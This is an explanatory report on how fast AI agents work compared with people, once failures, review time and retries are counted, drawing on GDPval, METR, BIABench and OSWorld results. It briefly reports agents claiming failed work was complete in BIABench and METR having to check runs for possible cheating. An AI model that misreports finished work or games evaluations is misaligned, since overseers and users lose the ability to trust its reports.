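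On another issue, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor 113, so the same agent would take about 13 minutes, less than the maintainer. But these times don't measure whether the work was usable. The contractor's solution scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning it needed changes before the team could use it, and the three models METR tried, all from 2024, scored zero in every attempt.

Five issues are too few to give a reliable average. Still, an agent that is several times faster than a newly hired contractor may be no faster than the person who would otherwise do the job.

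### What happens when only successes count

Wang and colleagues' figure of 8.5 and METR's "several times faster" both cover only successful work. Leaving out failures makes sense, because the time someone takes to get a wrong answer is not the time the job takes. But it also changes the average, because failed attempts differ from successful ones in more than their result.

Leaving out people's failed attempts makes people look faster. Kwa and colleagues had about 460 human attempts at one set of software tasks and used the times of the 286 that succeeded. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Suppose four people try a task, and two finish in 2 and 3 hours while the others give up after 6. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 2.4 hours. If the people who gave up would have needed more than 6 hours, the median for all four is at least 4.5 hours. An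 agent that takes half an hour is about 5 times as fast as the geometric mean and at least 9 times as fast as the median.

Kwa and colleagues had good reasons to drop the failures. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to a more promising task. It is therefore unclear how many failures show that a task takes longer. According to the January 2026 note, counting them in this way would increase the measured task lengths, and using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would add about 25 percent.

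Leaving out failures can make agents look faster than they are. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 tasks in analyzing microscope images, each taken from a published biological study. It scored the output from 0 to 1 by comparing it with reference results, usually from the same study. In the main test, six agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, tried each task three times. Runs that scored at least 0.5 took a median of 10 minutes, while runs that scored below 0.1 took 21. The low-scoring runs were slower for all six agents.

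Pan and colleagues did not time people, so their results give no speed ratio. A hypothetical example shows how failed attempts could lower such a ratio. Suppose a person needs 85 minutes for a job that an agent completes in 10 minutes when it succeeds, which makes the agent 8.5 times as fast. If half of the agent's attempts fail and each failure takes 21 minutes, the agent runs for an average of 31 minutes per success, and the ratio falls to 2.7. The time a person needs to check each attempt, covered in the next section, would reduce it further.

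Failed runs in *BIABench* took longer mainly because hard tasks took longer. Within a single task, time and score were almost unrelated. When Pan and colleagues sorted each task's runs by length, the average scores of the shortest and longest thirds differed by only 0.03. In the 70 cases where an agent's three runs at a task had clearly different scores, the longest run scored best in 20, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

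Differences between tasks were much larger. Claude Code took a median of 82 minutes to measure small spots in three-dimensional images, a task on which the best agent averaged only 0.05. It counted cells in flat images in 11 minutes, and the best agent scored at least 0.85 on that task. But agents failed quickly on some hard tasks. Claude Code took 11 minutes to measure how nuclear pores, tiny channels into the cell's nucleus, assemble over time, and no agent averaged more than 0.19 on that task.

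Dropping failed runs tends to drop the hard tasks, so the resulting speed ratio applies to the easier ones. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing people and agents on the same completed tasks, but their ratio of 8.5 still excludes the tasks that agents could not do. The exclusion made little difference in their study, where agents were about 8.8 times as fast over all the tasks. That may be because some failed runs ended early, offsetting any that ran long. Excluding failures can raise or lower the ratio, depending on whether failing agents tend to keep trying or stop.

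Someone using an agent at work cannot easily identify the failed runs and leave them out. Pan and colleagues found that neither a run's length nor an AI judge's assessment of its methods reliably indicated whether the result was right. In four of the six agents, the model itself wrote the closing message. These four agents delivered files but scored below 0.1 in 11 runs, and in 10 of those the model claimed that the work was complete.

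METR's own testing has a similar delay. It runs each agent six times per task, about 1,000 runs in all, which should take roughly a day. But the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and partly because people have to check runs in which the agent may have cheated.

### Equal time for both

RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, gives people and agents the same number of hours and compares their scores at the end, so the comparison isn't limited to successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues describe its seven original tasks, which include making a training program run faster, repairing a language model with scrambled word representations, and turning the small early model GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. Most of the tasks have no fixed end point, since a program can always run a little faster, so unfinished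 work still earns a score.

METR told its human experts to aim for the best score they could get in eight hours, not to finish quickly. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. In METR's 2024 results, the best agents led at two hours, and people led at eight and 32 hours.

With results like these, the speed ratio depends on which score counts as finished. People took longer than the best agent to reach the score it achieved in two hours. Completion times can be compared only for targets that both sides reach, so there is no speed ratio for the score people achieved in 32 hours, which the agent had not reached in the same time.

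METR's time horizons count each run as either a success or a failure, so METR had to choose a target score when it included RE-Bench. It used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that got most of the way to that score in 20 minutes and then stopped improving would count as a failure, even though a researcher in a hurry might find its work useful. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so people probably now need more than eight hours to overtake them on tasks like these.

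## Professional work when checking and retries are counted

Most of the timings so far cover only successful attempts. In most professional work, a person has to read the result to find out whether the agent succeeded, and that time has to be added to the agent's. OpenAI has measured this reading time for a wide range of jobs. When it is included, an agent that works 90 times as fast as an expert saves the expert about a tenth of the time.

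### The tasks and the three times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from real work products. It covers 44 occupations, which are the computer-based ones with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work, such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design file. The results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five from each occupation.

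Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with the expert's, without knowing which was which. The share of comparisons that the model wins is its win rate, *w*. Two graders picked the same winner only 71 percent of the time.

The speed calculation needs three more numbers:

- *H* is the time an expert takes to do the task, 404 minutes on average. The experts reported it themselves and other reviewers checked it.
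- *R* is the time an expert takes to review a model's work, 109 minutes on average. Software recorded how long each grader spent on a question the first time they saw it.
- *M* is the time the model takes. For GPT-5 it was about 4.5 minutes.

### One try, or as many as it takes

Suppose an expert asks the model for the work, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

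T₁ = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, which has a win rate of 39 percent, that is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. An expert working alone needs 404 minutes, so using the model makes the work 1.12 times as fast.

The expert could also ask again after a bad result and take over only after *n* failures. The second attempt happens only if the first fails, which has a probability of 1 − w, the third only if both fail, and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives

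Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

As *n* grows, the last term vanishes and the expected time approaches (M + R) / w. GPT-5 needs 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6 attempts per success, at 113.5 minutes each. That makes 291 minutes and a speedup of 1.39. Patwardhan and colleagues give these results for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Win rate | Model's time only | One try, then the expert | Unlimited tries |
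|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times as fast | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The slowest model in the table helps most. GPT-4o finishes in little over a minute, but an expert who keeps retrying it until the output is good enough takes more than twice as long as an expert working without it.

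An attempt takes M + R minutes and has a probability *w* of saving the expert *H* minutes, so it is worth making only if w × H is greater than M + R. With GPT-5's times, the win rate has to exceed 113.5 / 404, or about 28 percent. The same threshold applies to unlimited tries, because each further attempt saves time on average only if the win rate is above it. GPT-4o's attempts took 110 minutes each and saved an average of 51.

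Review time also limits the speedup. A perfect model that answered instantly would still leave 109 minutes of review, so it could make the work at most 404 / 109, or about 3.7, times as fast. Faster text generation would help little. On this benchmark Cerebras measured a 5.6-fold gain from its fastest service, which would cut GPT-5's 4.5 minutes to less than one but the one-try total only from 360 minutes to 356. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5's speedup with unlimited tries from 1.39 to 2.7 and the maximum to 7.4.

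### How firm these numbers are

The 109-minute review time may be longer than everyday checking takes. Graders had to read an unfamiliar request and its files, rank at least two pieces of work and explain their ranking. A manager checking a single report on a familiar subject might need less time.

The human time is also uncertain, because the paper's table of task statistics gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, not 404 minutes (6.7 hours). If the longer time is right, the ceiling is 5.2 and the threshold falls to 20 percent.

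Patwardhan and colleagues note that they count the time spent reviewing the model's work but not the expert's, although companies commonly check both. Adding 109 minutes of review to each expert task raises GPT-5's one-try speedup from 1.12 to 1.20. They also think their formula overstates the time spent on retries, because a professional would correct the instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

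The researchers also didn't count the time it takes to write the requests, which makes the model's time savings look larger. The requests spell out the full context, including where to find the data and how to format the result. One try with GPT-5 saves 44 minutes, so an expert who spends 44 minutes writing the request saves no time. When the researchers cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse.

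The formula also multiplies the average win rate by the average task time, which can overstate the time saved. Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the model tends to win where there is least time to save. In an invented example, one task takes a person an hour and has a 60 percent win rate, and another takes ten hours and has a 20 percent win rate. With 109 minutes of review for each and an instant model, using the averages gives a speedup of 1.07 times for one try. Working out each task separately gives 0.91, which means the work takes longer than it would without the model.

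The definition of success matters more than any of these. The formula counts an attempt as a failure if graders prefer the expert's version, even if the model's version is usable. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 29 percent bad or catastrophic, about 48 percent acceptable but weaker than the expert's, and 23 percent better than the expert's. An employer who accepts anything usable would keep about 82 percent of GPT-5's work, and one try would make the job 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.12 times.

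About 3 percent of the losing entries were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. These errors occurred in roughly one in 55 of all GPT-5's attempts. The paper warns that its calculation leaves out their cost. By its figures, one try with GPT-5 saves about $55 on a $361 task. If reviewers missed a tenth of the catastrophic errors, one would get through in every 550 tasks, and an average cost above about $30,000 per missed error would wipe out the savings. Mistakes in medicine or law can cost that much. Experts make expensive mistakes too, and the calculation also leaves those out.

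### Newer models

Win rates have roughly doubled since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval, counting both wins and ties. The paper defines *w* as wins alone, but its 39 percent for GPT-5 probably includes ties, since CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality* reports 38.8 percent for wins and ties together. The two scores should therefore be comparable.

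OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 is as fast per token as the model before it, but this doesn't establish how long it takes per task. The table assumes that every model takes 4.5 minutes per task, as GPT-5 did, and still uses the human times from 2025.

| Model | Wins or ties | One try, then the expert | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
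| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| A perfect model | 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If these assumptions hold, an expert working with GPT-5.5 would finish two to three times as much work as one working alone. If GPT-5.5 took an hour per task, the speedups would be 1.8x and 2.0x.

There isn't much more speed to gain from better answers. Even a 95 percent win rate would give a speedup of only 3.0 with one try and 3.4 with unlimited tries. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.5 on GDPval, though the improvement varied between kinds of work. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the successor and wrote 22 percent fewer tokens.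 A saving of that size would take about a minute off GPT-5's 4.5 minutes.

On harder work, models are again near the bottom of the first table. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on chip design, quantitative trading, cybersecurity and other fields where they expect AI to earn the most. The best model scored 12 percent. If that score is close to a success rate, and checking takes as large a share of the work as in GDPval, using the model would slow an expert down, as GPT-4o did.

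### When a second attempt fails like the first

The formula for unlimited tries assumes that every attempt at every task has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, which contradicts this assumption. If each run had a 50 percent chance of success, all six runs on a task would agree only about 3 percent of the time.

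The next table applies both assumptions to GDPval's times. Half of first attempts succeed under both. In the last column, a third of the tasks always succeed, a third never do, and the rest succeed half the time.

| Attempts before the expert takes over | Speedup if every attempt has an even chance | Speedup with METR's three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.09 |
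| 5 | 1.74 | 0.92 |

With the three groups, a failed first attempt means there is a two-thirds chance that the agent can't do the task at all. The next attempt then has a one in six chance of success, well below the 28 percent it needs to be worth reviewing, so the expert should take over after one failed attempt. An expert who relied on the average success rate and kept trying would end up slower than if they had never used the agent.

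METR's result seems to hold beyond GPT-5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count across METR's data in which all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome 83 percent of the time. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent.

However, nothing changes between these repeats. A professional who explains what was wrong gives the model a different task, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect the win rate to rise after each correction, though they didn't measure by how much. On METR's pattern, it would have to rise from 17 percent to at least 28 percent.

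The share of tasks that retries don't solve also depends on the model. OpenAI tested two models on SRE-Bench, which asks them to work out a program's logic without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four, so the three extra attempts solved fewer than a third of the tasks it had first missed. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96 percent within four. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0 to 99.2 percent, solving most of the tasks it had first missed.

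### Failure rates and the length of a task

Retries cost more on long tasks, because each attempt takes longer and is less likely to succeed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how much less likely. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the work as a person would do it. The probability of success is then

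P = 0.5^(t/h)

where *t* is the task's length in human time and *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life, after radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one in four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The expected number of independent attempts per success is 1/P, or 2^(t/h), which doubles with every extra half-life. If each attempt is *r* times as fast as a person, the speed ratio after retries is r / 2^(t/h). Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours and works eight times as fast as a person, and checking is free:

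| Human time for the task | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Agent time per success | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 1.4 | 11 minutes | 5.7 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 2 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 4 hours | 25% | 4 | 2 hours | 2 |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16 | 16 hours | 0.5 |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 256 | 512 hours | 0.03 |

The agent and the person break even at six hours. An agent twice as fast would break even at eight hours, and one four times as fast at ten, because each doubling of speed adds only one half-life, or two hours, to the break-even point. Doubling the half-life instead would move the break-even point to 12 hours.

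*Agent economics* (2026), a forum post, does the same calculation in money. It assumes a half-life of five hours, 22 cents for each step the agent takes and $150 for an hour of human work. An eight-hour task then takes three attempts and costs half as much as a person would, but a 40-hour task takes 256 attempts and costs $243,000, compared with $6,000 for a person. The post notes that real failures often leave usable work behind, which the model doesn't count.

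Ord found that his rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took this to mean that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The rule did less well on easy tasks. It implies that the 80 percent time horizon is about a third of the 50 percent one, while Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter.

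In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted an analysis that fits a more flexible curve to the same data, replacing the exponent t/h with (t/h)^k. His original rule is the case where k = 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people, and a value below 1 means that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. With k = 0.6, the 16-hour task in the table would need about 11 attempts instead of 256, and the speed ratio would be 0.7, so the agent would still be slower than the person.

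The falling failure rate probably does not describe what happens inside a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others and each has its own constant failure rate, agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain. The combined curve then flattens even though no agent gets more reliable as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot rule it out. Zhao compared repeated runs of the same task and found no sign of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results even pointed against a constant rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and the method relies on assumptions that the data can't test.

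Studies of agents on long tasks also give evidence against a falling failure rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the failure rate accelerates as agents take more steps. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22 percent of long tasks, compared with the 33 percent its results on short tasks implied if errors were independent. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in an early mistake. The pattern isn't general, though, because the paper's ten models averaged 50 percent on long tasks, well above the 34 percent that the same calculation gives from their 76 percent average on short ones.

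Retrying helps less with a mixture of easy and hard tasks than under Ord's original rule. If every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, enough attempts will eventually work, but a mixture may include tasks that the agent can't do however many times it tries.

### Checkpoints

Retrying a long task from the beginning discards everything the agent got right. With checkpoints, somebody checks each piece when it is finished, so a failure loses only that piece. Under Ord's constant rate, the invented agent above would need an average of 1.4 attempts for each hour-long piece of a 16-hour task. The whole task would take less than three hours instead of 512, and the speed ratio would return to 5.7.

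That assumes checking takes no time. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, the job takes 8.5 hours, again mostly spent on checking, and the ratio falls to 1.9. Half-hour pieces need too many checks and four-hour pieces fail too often, so both give a ratio of about 1.3. The best length is between one and two hours, close to the agent's half-life.

*Agent economics* estimates that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces would cut an agent's cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times, including the cost of each handover between pieces. But the paper warns that an agent working on the seventh piece lacks whatever it would have learned from the first six, and that some work, such as designing a system, can't be split into independent pieces. A check partway through can also miss a mistake that only shows up later.

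### When software does the checking

Programs can check some kinds of work in seconds. A test suite can run new code, for example, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Nobody then has to read the failures, so many copies can try the same task at once. If each has a probability *p* of success and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

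1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

in the time of a single attempt. If software could judge GDPval tasks, five copies of GPT-5 would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one winning entry, and ten would have a 99 percent chance. They would finish in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as the expert, where a human reviewer allows a speedup of 1.4. Each attempt cost about 76 cents, so ten would cost less than $8 against $361 for the expert.

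Correlated failures also limit the gain from running more copies. If failures follow METR's pattern, the chance of success is 50 percent with one copy and never exceeds 67 percent, however many copies run. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69 percent of SRE-Bench tasks across four attempts.

AI models can only partly replace the missing software. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to grade GDPval entries, and it agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent agreement between experts. They also had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts and used a longer prompt that told the model doing the work to check its files carefully. They credit the prompt with raising the win rate by 5 points. A perfect judge choosing among four independent attempts would have raised it from 39 percent to 86 percent.

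An imperfect check is more likely to let bad work through as the number of copies grows. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad attempt in 20. On a task that the agent can't do, a single attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing, but with ten attempts the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. A company that runs more copies to save time needs a stricter test, or it will accept more bad work on the tasks the agent is least able to do.

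## Operating a desktop computer

In the office study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, agents wrote programs to do nearly everything and finished 8.5 times as fast as people. Some software can't be operated by a program because it can only be used through its windows, menus and buttons. A computer-use agent uses these as a person does. It receives a picture of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and receives a new picture showing the result. In 2025 these agents were far slower than people. By September 2026 the fastest took about as long as people on short tasks and much less time on long ones, though they left many of the long ones unfinished.

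### Twelve minutes to change the line spacing

Most of the measurements use the OSWorld benchmark. *OSWorld* (2024) describes 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications, each with scripts that set up the computer and check the result. Epoch AI notes that most of the tasks need fewer than ten clicks, text entries or key commands, and would take a person a few minutes.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 of the tasks. It reports that a computer-use agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs of a document, and estimates that a person with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds. That would make the agent at least 24 times slower.

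Agent S2 and GTA1 both called a large model several times for each action. S2 made one call to plan the next step and another after the action to check whether it had worked. GTA1 requested several plans at once and had a judge model pick one. In both agents, a smaller model turned instructions such as "click the blue Open button" into positions on the screen. The large-model calls took about 87 percent of S2's time and over 90 percent of GTA1's. Taking screenshots and carrying out the clicks took under 4 percent.

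The calls also got slower as a task went on, because each prompt contained the screenshots from all the earlier steps. Late steps could take three times as long as the first ones. S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account that could open only one folder. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long.

Many steps achieved nothing. When the small model clicked in the wrong place, the planner often issued the same click instruction again. GTA1 failed to make Bing the default search engine and spent 72 of its 100 permitted steps in loops, one of which lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

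Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out the shortest sequence of actions a person would need for each of the 369 tasks. They concluded that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They got this range by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4 percent, by its efficiency score, which is 15.6 percent, or 9.6 percent if several actions that need only one look at the screen count as a single step. The efficiency score also drops when an agent uses steps on tasks it fails, so the range isn't a simple ratio of steps taken to steps needed. If failed tasks used half the permitted steps, the successful ones would have taken 1.3 to 2.2 times as many steps as necessary. The paper's first version gave a range of 1.4 to 2.7.

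### Timing agents on identical machines

Timings of computer-use agents are hard to compare because teams test them on different machines with different software. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that gives every agent the same virtual machine. The timing runs from when the agent receives the instruction to when it ends the task or reaches a limit, and excludes preparing the machine, starting the agent and grading the result.

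The team dropped 74 OSWorld tasks, most of them because they depend on live websites. They picked 50 of the remaining 295 so that agents' scores on the small set would match their scores on the full one. In September 2026 they tested 56 configurations, each a combination of a model, a harness and settings such as the amount of reasoning. The table shows six of them. Scores include partial credit, and mean times include failed attempts.

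| Configuration | Score | Time per task | Cost per task | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.01 | 1,063 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 1,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 89.5 s | $0.53 | 1,579 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 2,060 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 1,564 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 10,435 |

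People succeeded on 72.36 percent of the original OSWorld tasks, with a median time of 111.94 seconds. These figures measure different things from Astra's, so a direct comparison, which would make Astra at low effort look more accurate than a person and 1.25 times as fast, is not reliable.

The figures for people come from all 369 tasks, and Astra's come from 50 that exclude live websites. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 based on agents' scores, so people's median time on them may be above or below 112 seconds. The human time is a median and Astra's is a mean. A few very long tasks raise a mean much more than a median, so the mean human time was probably above 112 seconds and Astra's median was probably below 89.5. Using the same measure for both would therefore favor the agent. The scoring also differs, because OSWorld originally marked each task as a pass or a fail. The fairer figure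 to compare with people's 72 percent is the 87.2 percent of tasks that Astra fully completed.

Astra's lead over the human reference is therefore small and uncertain, and most agents have no lead. Only 8 of the 56 configurations averaged less than 112 seconds, and 7 of those used OpenAI models.

Retrying would hardly have helped. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra five times on the whole set, and it completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. If a person had to do the failed tasks by hand, at 112 seconds each, the average time per task would be 89.5 + 0.128 × 112, or about 104 seconds. If checking the result then took more than eight seconds, the agent would be slower overall than the person. But the person is free while the agent works, so handing over the task still saves them time if writing the request and checking the result take less than about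 98 seconds in total.

### Tasks that take a person an hour and a half

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a successor with 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours of active work. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an outdated web portal. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank's website, and respond to a message that changes the claim's requirements partway through. Each task has an average of 27 scoring points. Programs do most of the checking, and AI models judge a small part of the score. In June 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and earned 54.8 percent of the partial credit.

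Astra did better in September. On the 52 tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected, it earned 75.0 percent of the partial credit at high effort and took a mean of 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes. The median time for people was 1.6 hours, so Astra was about 6.3 times as fast, though this again compares a mean on 52 tasks with a median on 108.

It also counts unfinished work as finished. An expense claim with a quarter of its requirements missing may be useless until someone completes it. If completing it takes a person a quarter of the usual time, or 24 minutes, the job takes 39 minutes instead of 96 and the ratio falls to 2.4, before counting the time needed to find out what is missing. Astra earned full credit on 13 of the 52 tasks at every reasoning setting, and it took a mean of 817 seconds on these at high effort. They may well be easier than the typical task, so 1.6 hours is probably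 the wrong human time for them.

The two benchmarks still suggest that agents get faster relative to people as desktop tasks get longer. The median human time is about 48 times as long on the second benchmark as on the first, whereas Astra's mean time at low effort rose only tenfold, from 89.5 to 904 seconds. Long tasks involve more reading, comparing and writing, which models do quickly, while short tasks are mostly clicking. But agents may save some of that time by skipping work. In the June tests, they spent under 7 percent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

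### Fewer looks at the screen

An agent works on a desktop task in rounds, and in each round the model looks at the screen, decides what to do and acts. The total time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. Aggarwal and colleagues varied the settings to see what affected this total.

| Change | Rounds per task | Time per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low to medium reasoning | 56 to 33 | 492 to 268 s | 33.6 to 57.6% |
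| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low to medium reasoning | 19 to 29 | 127 to 250 s | 91.6%, unchanged |
| GPT-6 Astra, shorter software delays | 5.9 to 8.2 | 89.5 to 99.0 s | 90.8 to 90.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one action per response | 7.1 to 16.5 | 127 to 183 s | 91.6%, unchanged |

In every row, the time rose or fell with the number of rounds.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took little more than half as long per task at medium reasoning effort as at low, even though it wrote more than twice as many tokens. At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it. Dividing the times by the number of rounds gives about 8.8 seconds per round at low effort and 8.2 at medium, although the model wrote over four times as many tokens per round at medium. Most of each round was therefore spent on something other than writing,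 and the extra reasoning added little time compared with the rounds it saved.

More reasoning helps only when it prevents mistakes. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash already scored 91.6 percent at low effort, and medium effort doubled its time without raising its score. On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, though, medium effort raised its score from 35.3 to 59.9 percent and its time by about half.

**Software delay.** After each action, standard test software waits two seconds for the application to respond, then takes a screenshot. Sending the action and the screenshot brings the total to 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per action. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that takes 2 to 28 milliseconds per action. For Astra at low effort, this cut software delay from 12.68 to 0.34 seconds per task, but total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

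The screenshots were arriving too early. In one task, Astra opened the Save As window, but the screenshot was taken before the window appeared. Astra requested another, which arrived 5.8 seconds later and showed the window. A pause of a tenth of a second would have been enough, but the model can't see the screen between screenshots, and each extra one requires another round. Over an average task, the faster connection saved about 12 seconds, but the model's own time grew by 18 seconds and the pauses it requested grew by nearly 4.

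Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to training, since models learned to use desktops with the usual delays. A model trained on the faster connection might avoid the extra rounds. That would save at most about 12 of the 90 seconds, because the model itself takes up the rest of the time.

Astra can click a field, type into it and press Enter in a single response, without taking a screenshot in between. When the researchers forced it to take a new screenshot after every action, its time at extra high effort rose from 127 to 183 seconds, while its score stayed the same. It used fewer actions (16.5 instead of 19.9) but needed more than twice as many rounds.

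Abhyankar and colleagues had pointed to this saving in 2025. By their count, an average spreadsheet task takes a person 13.2 actions but only 4.5 looks at the screen. Planning ahead saves the most time when the agent also finds a shorter method. In one of five runs at cleaning up a column of movie titles, Astra entered a single formula for all the rows and finished in 40 seconds. In another, it entered formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds.

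Combining actions can also go wrong, because one action may change the screen so that the next no longer works. Kimi K3 was faster with combined actions at low and maximum effort, but at high effort they slowed it from 305 seconds to 358 and made it slightly less accurate.

**Tokens.** The fastest of the accurate agents write few tokens. Astra at high effort and Kimi K3 at maximum effort both scored 89.6 percent, but Astra took 101 seconds and Kimi took 444. Kimi averaged about 24 tokens per second of task time, compared with Astra's 16, but took 4.4 times as long because it wrote more than six times as many tokens. At a common speed of 100 tokens per second, with no other delays on the model's side, Astra at low effort would need only about 30 seconds per task instead of 89.5. A faster service could close some of that gap, but part of it is time spent reading screenshots and waiting for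 a server.

The harness also affects speed and accuracy. At low effort, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna took 74 seconds when the team called it directly and 145 seconds through Codex, but it scored 14 points higher through Codex. At medium effort, calling it directly was both faster and more accurate.

### Interfaces built for people

A person watches the screen continuously and can react as soon as a window opens, while Astra at low effort gets a still picture of the screen about every 15 seconds. In *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 300 tasks, people averaged 201 seconds and 67.5 steps per task, or about 3 seconds a step. An agent with 15-second rounds must do about five steps' worth of work in each round to match that pace.

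Some controls disappear in under 15 seconds, so an agent with an excellent average time can still fail every task that depends on them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives examples such as countdown links and the prompts that appear briefly while a computer starts. It proposes counting the looks an agent gets while the control is available, then scoring the share left when it acts, including the current look. An agent that gets four looks and presses the button on the second scores three quarters, and one that misses scores zero. Because this measure doesn't depend on hardware speed, the paper also recommends reporting the share of real deadlines that agents miss.

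Software that imitates a mouse and keyboard adds errors of its own. Aggarwal and colleagues tried 94 kinds of input through a commonly used tool, and 11 failed. The tool typed ">" for "<", for example, and dropped accented letters. One harness turned a model's request to scroll down into a long scroll upward. An agent that has chosen the right action then spends further rounds finding out why it failed. The team fixed these faults before taking any timings, so agents using the uncorrected tools would probably get worse results than the team reported.

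The results above also come from a single operating system, because OSWorld runs on Linux. On Linux, the three leading models in tests by Shen and colleagues all beat people, with Gemini 4 Argon completing 95.8 percent of tasks compared with 74.6 percent for people. On Apple's macOS, the best model completed 54.2 percent and people 79.8 percent. On the iPhone's system, the best model completed 41.7 percent and people 75.2 percent. Agents clicked the control next to the right one, forgot what they had copied from another application, or left changes unsaved. One sent the same transfer twice in a mock banking app. A speed ratio based only on tasks that agents complete would leave out more than half of the iPhone tasks.

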